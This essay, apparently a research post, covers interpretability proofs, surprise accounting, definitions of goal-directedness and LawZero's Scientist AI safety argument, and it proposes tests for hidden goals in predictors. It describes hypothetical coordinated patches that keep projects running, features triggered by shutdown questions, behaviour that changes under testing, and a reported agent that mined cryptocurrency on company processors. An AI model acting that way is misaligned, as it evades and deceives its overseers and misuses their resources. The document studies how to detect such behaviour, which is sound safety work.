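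To shorten the proof further, they avoid going through all those triples. For example, they find the most harmful effect any last number could have and assume it every time, instead of pairing each possible maximum with each possible last number. This is always safe, but it describes situations that never occur.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
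| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent |
| Check combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
| Avoid the triples, with careful bounds | About 2 million | 70.2 per cent |
| The same, with one of the bounds cruder | About 2 million | 34.9 per cent |

The networks are the same in every row, so the guarantee falls only because of what the proofs don't account for. Ablation measures how well the network performs when an unexplained part is removed or set to its average, while a proof has to assume that each unexplained part takes the value that hurts performance most.

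Small unexplained terms can therefore make a proof useless when there are many of them. Suppose the right answer leads by 15 in the logits, and 20 unexplained terms each add 1 to that lead or subtract 1 from it. If their signs are random, they cancel the lead on about one in 5,000 inputs. But without information about the signs, a proof must allow for all 20 subtracting, so it can't guarantee the right answer on any input. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

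Better explanations gave better guarantees. Proofs that assumed attention depends only on the size of each number gave the strongest guarantees for the networks where that was closest to true, even among proofs of the same length. But the relationship was loose (R² = 0.41 for the proof type with the clearest trend), and these networks were small enough to check exhaustively. Researchers can't do that with a language model, which also has far more places where details left out of an explanation can accumulate.

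### Charging an explanation for its length

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside it in 2024, proposes assuming that the unexplained parts have no special structure, and revising the conclusion if somebody finds some. People reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but since they have no known pattern, a tenth is the best guess. An ARC visitor estimated the maximum-finding network's accuracy this way and came much closer to the true figure than the proofs did. Unlike the proofs, the estimate is not a guarantee, and it fails exactly when the unexplained parts do work together.

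Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge how complete an explanation is. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

The first term counts everything about the explanation that could have been different, so a longer explanation adds more to the total. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that takes eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation the total is 256 bits.

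The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Adding this fact to the explanation takes 1 bit and brings the total down to about 107. Adding a pattern in the NOT gates takes 15 more bits and barely changes the total. But that pattern, together with one in the AND and OR gates that takes another 7 bits, shows that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE. The full explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

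A long list of patches does badly by this measure. Suppose a network gives the right yes-or-no answer for all 256 settings of eight switches, and a rule that takes 23 bits to state explains 224 of them. Each of the remaining 32 answers leaves 1 bit of surprise. A researcher could explain these with patches, each giving the answer, yes or no, when five particular switches are in particular positions. Such a patch covers eight settings. There are 56 ways to choose the five switches, 32 ways to set them and two answers, or 3,584 possible patches, so specifying one takes about 11.8 bits, while the patch removes only 8 bits of surprise.

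| Explanation | Cost of the explanation (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| 32 narrow patches, no rule | 378 | 0 | 378 |
| The rule alone | 23 | 32 | 55 |
| The rule and four narrow patches | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| The rule and one broad patch | 33 | 0 | 33 |

The broad patch in the last row depends on only three switches, so it covers all 32 leftover settings and takes only 9.8 bits to describe. The four narrow patches also leave nothing unexplained, but the total number of bits is higher than for the rule alone, which leaves 32 cases unexplained. The exact bit counts depend on which patches the researcher considers possible, and there is no agreed way to choose.

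A long list can still be a good explanation. ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation of a network if no shorter one exists. Rules can also be worth their length when each covers many inputs. Llama3-8B gets about 88,000 of the 90,601 additions up to 300 + 300 right, and with 601 possible sums, that is roughly 800,000 bits of surprise. Giving each of the 3,200 important neurons one of 100 labels would take about 21,000 bits. That would be an excellent explanation if the labels alone predicted the model's answers. But a label such as "results between 150 and 180" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron fires or how much it raises each answer's score, and specifying those numbers would take more bits.

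### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. For ARC, explaining a network means deriving its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. An explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands by this standard has 32 parameters.

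ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list and report the position of its second-largest number. The smallest reads two numbers and has ten parameters. Its calculation splits into a few regions, and in each one the output is a weighted difference of the two inputs. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters takes 14 bits, and comparing the two weights in four of the regions takes 4. In the last two regions the weights have to match to within one part in 2,048, and checking this takes about 22 bits. The total is about 40 bits. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

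The network that defeated ARC reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Parts of it are quite readable. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far, approximately as follows:

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = the amount by which the new number exceeds neuron 2 + neuron 4, or zero

If the list begins 3, 5, 4, the pair of neurons goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and their sums are 3, 5 and 5, the largest number so far at each step. Three other neurons track how far the largest number exceeds the newest one. Two of them leave out one recent entry, and the third leaves out nothing. Leaving out an entry helps because the maximum without the 5 is 4, the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time.

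But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the neurons of the hand-built version. The approximation errors also grew with the more complex neurons. So ARC can't derive the 95.3 per cent figure from the weights, even though it knows a good method for the task and can see part of it in the network. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would measure that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching the precision of random sampling with the same amount of computing would be a major breakthrough.

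ARC's standard is much stricter than the one most interpretability researchers use, and a person could reasonably say they understand this network in outline. But the arithmetic neurons of Llama3-8B are part of a network with about eight billion parameters, and no one has come close to deriving its accuracy from them.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete explanation may not be the only one. The vector (3, 1) is 3 steps along the first axis and 1 along the second, but it is also 2 steps of (1, 1) plus 1 step of (1, −1). Both descriptions are exact, and nothing in the vector itself favours either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can likewise split the same activity in a language model into readable features in more than one way.

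Some researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, while others find a circuit first and then interpret it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) as showing that neither approach leads to a unique answer, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. A good fit is therefore evidence that an explanation is possible, but researchers need further experiments to rule out other explanations.

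Sun and Toneva ask an easier question, whether two networks share an explanation, whatever that explanation is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering the parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether the internal vectors of one network's variants are more similar to that network's vectors than to the other's. If there is no consistent difference, the score, called congruity, is close to 1.

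They calibrated the score on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six versions by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. All of them were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the methods. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

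On a task where language models must work out which of two people receives something, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, while the average between the two families was 0.13. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the families use different circuits. If the score is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one, as Sun and Toneva suggest for Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

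However, the method makes its variants by altering the parts of a network outside the circuit, so it assumes those parts don't matter. Two networks could score close to 1 and still differ there. The score also doesn't identify the explanation they share or show that it is complete.

### What each kind of result permits

Hu and colleagues set out which conclusions each type of evidence supports. Reading a quantity from a network's state shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. In OLMo-2-1B, for example, a probe could read a belief, but swapping that belief failed to steer the predictions.

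An intervention that changes the output shows that a component matters, but the change may be consistent with several accounts of the component's role. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, in which suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover when the same region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect was larger than the region's own contribution to song. Ablating part of a network can also make its contribution look too small, when later components compensate for the loss.

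To show what a component does, researchers have to predict which quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. For example, changing the carried 1 to a 0 in a network that does column addition should lower the answer by exactly ten. Showing how components work together requires disturbing the connections between them and measuring the intermediate results.

Hu and colleagues also recommend checking what stays the same across networks. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even though the components that carried it out changed. An explanation in terms of individual neurons could therefore fail to apply to another network, even if a more general explanation still did.

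By these standards, the 0.96 for Llama3-8B shows that the circuit's components matter, and the tests that switched off neurons by label give evidence about those neurons' roles. Neither result directly tests the claim that no single procedure coordinates the neurons. Researchers could test it by blocking the connections from indirect neurons, such as the one that responds when the second number ends in 8, to the direct neurons that promote the answer 158, and recording which direct neurons change.

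## Whether message passing plus patches shows that a network has no goals

Suppose researchers explain most of a trained predictor as belief propagation and most of the rest as local patches, leaving a small part unexplained. Whether this shows that the predictor has no goals depends on what counts as a goal and on whether the patches work together.

### What the claim denies

The non-agency claim is that a trained network does not choose its outputs to bring about some outcome. Its outputs can still have effects. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, even if the forecaster doesn't care whether the bank survives. The network can also represent people's goals, as any good predictor of people must.

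People can also build an agent around a network that has no goals, by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step until a task is finished. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, calls this explicit agency because the goal is visible in the program. The non-agency claim is about implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. LawZero traces it to language-model training, in which pre-training teaches a model to imitate people who express goals and reinforcement learning then rewards it for achieving things. In one of the essay's examples, Alibaba researchers reported that an AI agent at the company opened a connection to an outside address and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency.

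The 2025 Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. An intelligent person with locked-in syndrome has none. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its observations has no such preference, but it has one if its designers give double weight to one class. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three properties to be dangerous in the ways they describe. They want Scientist AI to be intelligent, with few affordances and no goal-directedness.

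Affordances depend mostly on what people connect a network's outputs to, so a researcher examining the weights would look for goal-directedness. By this definition, that is a component that pushes the outputs towards one of two outcomes when the evidence supports both equally. The definition is broad enough that a network that always rounds up would also have a slight preference. The proposal adds that a goal requires a persistent state, and Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions. But the weights persist and can store the same preference for every question.

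Hubinger and colleagues give a narrower definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. To apply this definition to a network, a researcher would look for a set of candidates, a score for each, and a step in which the scores determine the output. The Sokoban network fits only partly, because its candidate routes compete but nothing in it appears to measure their length.

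MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use behaviour alone. They model a system as if it pursued a certain goal with some level of skill, and measure how much better this predicts its choices than guessing does:

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the real choices under the best goal-based model − log-probability under random guessing

In one example, a mouse stands between two places where cheese may appear and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse also gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that walks at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect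 the outcome.

The same calculation applies to a weather forecaster. If rain and dry weather are equally likely and the forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, the forecaster scores 0.19 for the goal of being right. Every accurate predictor is therefore goal-directed towards accuracy by this measure. The claim that a predictor is not an agent is only worth testing for other outcomes, such as whether somebody approves a plan after reading the forecast.

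### The inference, written out

The argument from message passing to the absence of goals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the network's computation is message passing.
2. Message passing only estimates.
3. The patches are local and blind to consequences.
4. So the network pursues nothing.

The first premise is certain for Garcia Satorras and Welling's hybrid, but not for the transformers trained on trees, because nobody has traced messages in them. The word "most" also makes the condition weak, since a component that matters on very few inputs hardly changes an average score.

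Whether message passing only estimates depends on what the variables stand for. In the snow example, the train is late 70 per cent of the time after snow. Suppose it has snowed, a snowplough would cut that figure to 20 per cent, and there is an even chance that the railway sends the plough. Belief propagation then estimates an 80 per cent chance that the train is on time if the plough goes out.

Suppose someone enters "the train is on time" as evidence before the plough has left, then reads the marginal for the plough. The message from the train is 0.80 for sending the plough and 0.30 for not sending it. After multiplying each by the prior of one half and normalising, the algorithm gives a 73 per cent probability of sending the plough. If that number decides whether the plough goes out, the system favours the action that makes the train more likely to be on time, even though every message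 is computed as in the textbook.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the general version of this. A goal can be written as a probability distribution over what an agent would like to observe, and any bounded utility function over observations is the logarithm of such a distribution, up to a constant. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold improbable and acts to get warm. In Levine's words, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true." So a researcher who finds only message passing still has to check which values the network treats as observed and whether one of its variables stands for its own output. The premise holds if the observed values are real observations and the output is only a marginal.

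The third premise combines two properties that don't always occur together. The filters in the Sokoban network are local, but together they plan a route. A patch can also depend on something that predicts consequences without calculating any itself. For example, a patch might lower an estimate of harm whenever the question mentions an official who could stop a project. It reads only a few words of the input, but its effect is to keep projects running.

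Message passing plus patches doesn't by itself show that a network has no goals, because patches that have no goals individually can together steer the network toward one. The argument also needs the premise that the patches are not coordinated.

### Why goals would need coordinated machinery

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a general reason to expect that premise to hold. They argue that a persistent goal in a complex world requires many coordinated choices, each adapted to the circumstances, and a network with random starting weights is very unlikely to have that coordination. The ideal predictor that training aims at has no goals either, so they see the main risk as a goal that forms during training.

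In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses Go to estimate the probability of reaching a goal by chance. If about one move in 100 is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio proposes the logarithm of such a probability as a score for agency, which is about 664 bits here. He concludes that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

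The Go figure applies to moves picked separately at random. A network that contains a search routine gets all 100 moves from the same routine, so the relevant probability is that of training producing the routine. This could be far higher than 10^−200, and rewarding wins during training would raise it further. The argument therefore depends heavily on what training rewards.

### LawZero's safety argument

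Bengio and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a bound. Their predictor estimates the probability of a statement in a given context. It is trained towards a Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe given a fixed prior and dataset. The data separate facts from claims, so "the bridge is safe" and "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" are different statements. The predictor can therefore learn to explain what people say without imitating them.

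Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it, rather than giving no answer, would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have named. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if the guarded system still raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount over a whole deployment.

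The central result is:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups predictors by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, among networks with random starting weights. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The grouping matters because training lowers the loss, which by itself changes the mix of predictors. Comparing predictors with similar losses shows whether training favours the dangerous ones beyond this effect.

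Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. They expect C to stay moderate because of consequence-invariant training, in which the later effects of the network's outputs never influence its updates. For example, developers are not allowed to choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them, but they can record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run.

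The formal definition uses symmetry. If two future outcomes are interchangeable given the prior and the past, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, with odds influenced by the published forecast. A predictor with the same symmetry can't hold the marker at +5, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. But it can hold the marker at 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

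Networks trained on exact marginals meet the informal version of the condition, since the right answers are fixed before training starts. The Sokoban network doesn't meet it, because its rewards depended on where the boxes ended up. Its planning may therefore not be typical of a predictor.

Forecasts that influence what they forecast are harder, because a predictor could lower its error by making its forecasts come true. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking only hypothetical questions during training, such as how probable an event would be if the system answered 30 per cent. They say ensuring accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

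### What the argument assumes

The proof takes a few lines of algebra if C is assumed to be moderate. Bengio and colleagues give plausibility arguments for this assumption but don't prove it, and they say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They also offer a weaker result that doesn't need the assumption. With enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if the posterior is safe over a whole deployment. That safety is also an assumption, since many releases that are acceptable one by one could add up to a harm.

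The argument that R is small assumes that a predictor can be wrong in many independent ways. In an idealised case from the paper, errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are 10,000 directions, and 100 of them matter for the harm. On average those 100 account for 1 per cent of the squared error, and the probability that they account for 10 per cent or more is below 10^−150. If the errors are correlated so that they can vary in only 100 directions, one of which matters for the harm, the average share is still 1 per cent, but the probability that it reaches 10 per cent rises to about one in 800.

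The paper concedes that this rarity can disappear if the harmful errors line up with directions that barely change the loss. It also counts roughly one dimension for every question the predictor could answer, which seems like too many. All of a network's answers come from the same weights, so small changes to the weights can't move its answers in more independent directions than there are weights.

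At some levels of loss, dangerous predictors are also probably not rare. The guardrail compares the expected harm from releasing an answer with the expected harm from withholding it. A predictor that gives the same estimate for both lets everything through, and untrained networks are probably close to this. If such a network guarded a chatbot that harms its users, it would count as dangerous because it lacks skill, even though it has no goal. A more detailed bound in the paper's appendix reduces this problem by weighting each level of loss by how often predictors end up there after training.

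The argument leaves out harm from honest mistakes, misuse, hostile questions, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between predictors. It also uses the posterior rather than the truth to assess danger, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

### Twenty wrong answers

In the paper's example of a mental health chatbot, a severe harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each misjudgement had a probability of 1 per cent and they were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and point out that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example depends almost entirely on that assumption.

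Suppose a harm requires 20 answers that all wrongly call a risky step safe, and each answer has a 5 per cent chance of this error. The table compares three ways the errors could arise.

| Source of the errors | Any one answer wrong | Any two answers both wrong | All 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent patches | 5 per cent | 0.25 per cent | About 10^−26 |
| Mostly independent patches, plus a shared feature that is active in one set of 20 in 1,000 | 5 per cent | 0.34 per cent | About 0.1 per cent |
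| One shared feature behind every error | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |

The middle row is the worrying one. The answers are as accurate as those from independent patches, and pairs of errors are only slightly more common, but the probability that all 20 answers are wrong is about 10^23 times higher. Whether the patches are coordinated matters far more than how many there are. If extra independent patches doubled the error rate to 10 per cent, the probability of 20 errors would still be only 10^−20.

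The harm must also require nearly all the errors, because if any five wrong answers in a set of 20 were enough, independent patches would cause it by accident in about 0.3 per cent of sets.

Errors can share a cause without serving a goal. A thermometer that reads two degrees low is wrong in the same direction every time, and belief propagation on the triangle overestimated all three variables because of one loop. Errors like these can be as harmful as deliberate ones, but the non-agency claim would still be true of the network that made them.

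### Predicting someone else's plan

A network that predicts the next move of a good Sokoban player has to work out the player's route, or something close to it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that an honest predictor will model planning and deception in others. Finding planning machinery inside a predictor therefore doesn't refute the claim that it is not an agent.

The claim that a network has no goals is harder to support if the network can work out which message would persuade an official. Such a network has most of what it would need to persuade one itself, and that result would only have to influence its own answer to the official. To support the claim, researchers would have to trace how the network uses the plan. The plan should affect the output only as a forecast of what the planner being modeled will do, and it should change when that planner's aims change.

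Bengio and colleagues expect goals to be hard to hide because the predictor's reasoning goes through written statements that people can inspect. They accept that some internal representations may never appear in those statements. An explanation in terms of message passing could help there because it covers the weights directly, but only for the part of the network it explains. The shared feature in the table could be in the residue. It could also respond only to unusual inputs that random tests would probably miss, such as questions about shutting the system down.

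### Tests of coordination

One test for goals is whether the network's errors tend to favour a particular outcome. On small problems, researchers can compare each answer with the exact marginal and record whether the error would make a named outcome more likely if people acted on it. If the errors had no relation to that outcome, about half should favour it, so more than about 530 out of 1,000 independent errors would be suspicious.

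A network's estimates can lean one way for reasons other than a preference, such as rare harms appearing too seldom in the training data. Relabelling the problem helps to separate these causes from a preference. In the earlier example, the probability of snow given a late colleague is 46 per cent. If the same numbers describe a faulty brake and a warning light, the probability of a faulty brake given the warning light should also be 46 per cent. If the network's answers differ, the 2025 proposal would treat that broken symmetry as a sign of goal-directedness, but the network could also have learned different habits for the two subjects.

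Researchers can also look for a shared cause by ablating one feature at a time, or swapping its activity, and counting how many errors disappear together. In the middle row of the table, ablating the shared feature lowers each answer's error rate only from 5 per cent to about 4.9 per cent, but it lowers the probability of 20 errors from one in 1,000 to less than 10^−26. Researchers who measured only average accuracy would classify that feature as unimportant.

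The 2026 paper suggests a related search, in which researchers would train many networks as predictors from different random starts, group them by loss, and look for dangerous ones in each group. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also proposes checking whether quantities that training uses, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, training could favor dangerous networks by accident.

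A third test changes the consequences of an answer but not the facts. Levine describes a thermostat that someone has rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adjust because it has no model of what its signal does. A system would need such a model to keep reaching its target after changes like this.

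Researchers could ask a predictor for the probability that it snowed last night, and state in the input that a high estimate will close the school, that it will keep the school open, or that nobody will read it. The estimate should be the same each time. The question has to be about the past, because a forecast that can affect the event it predicts should vary with how it will be used. Researchers should also say that a coin toss decided the consequence, since otherwise the mention of closing a school could be evidence of snow.

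If the estimate is too low in every version, the network has a fixed bias. If it moves up or down to keep the school open each time, the network is steering. Levine raises the problem that the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, and this test helps with it. A low estimate could come from a mistaken belief about last night's weather or from a preference for open schools, but the belief shouldn't depend on a coin toss. A network could still behave differently when its input looks like a test.

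| Result | Claim it would allow |
|---|---|
| Message passing matches the outputs, and nobody has tested the patches | The network estimates well on inputs like those tested |
| Errors don't favour any outcome tested | No sign of steering towards those outcomes on such inputs |
| In addition, the patches fail independently | Coordinated errors would have to come from the residue or from unusual inputs |
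| In addition, answers stay the same when their consequences change | Good evidence that the network doesn't pursue the outcomes tested |
| Patches share a cause, but the errors ignore consequences | The network has a common bias, which may be dangerous without being a goal |
| Errors change so as to keep favouring one outcome | The non-agency claim is probably false for that outcome |

All of these tests require researchers to name the outcomes in advance. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose partly relaxes this requirement, because it can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. A low score would then count against every goal in the class, but only for the behaviour observed. The class still has to contain the goal that matters, and a large class needs much more data, because with only a few answers some goal will fit by chance.
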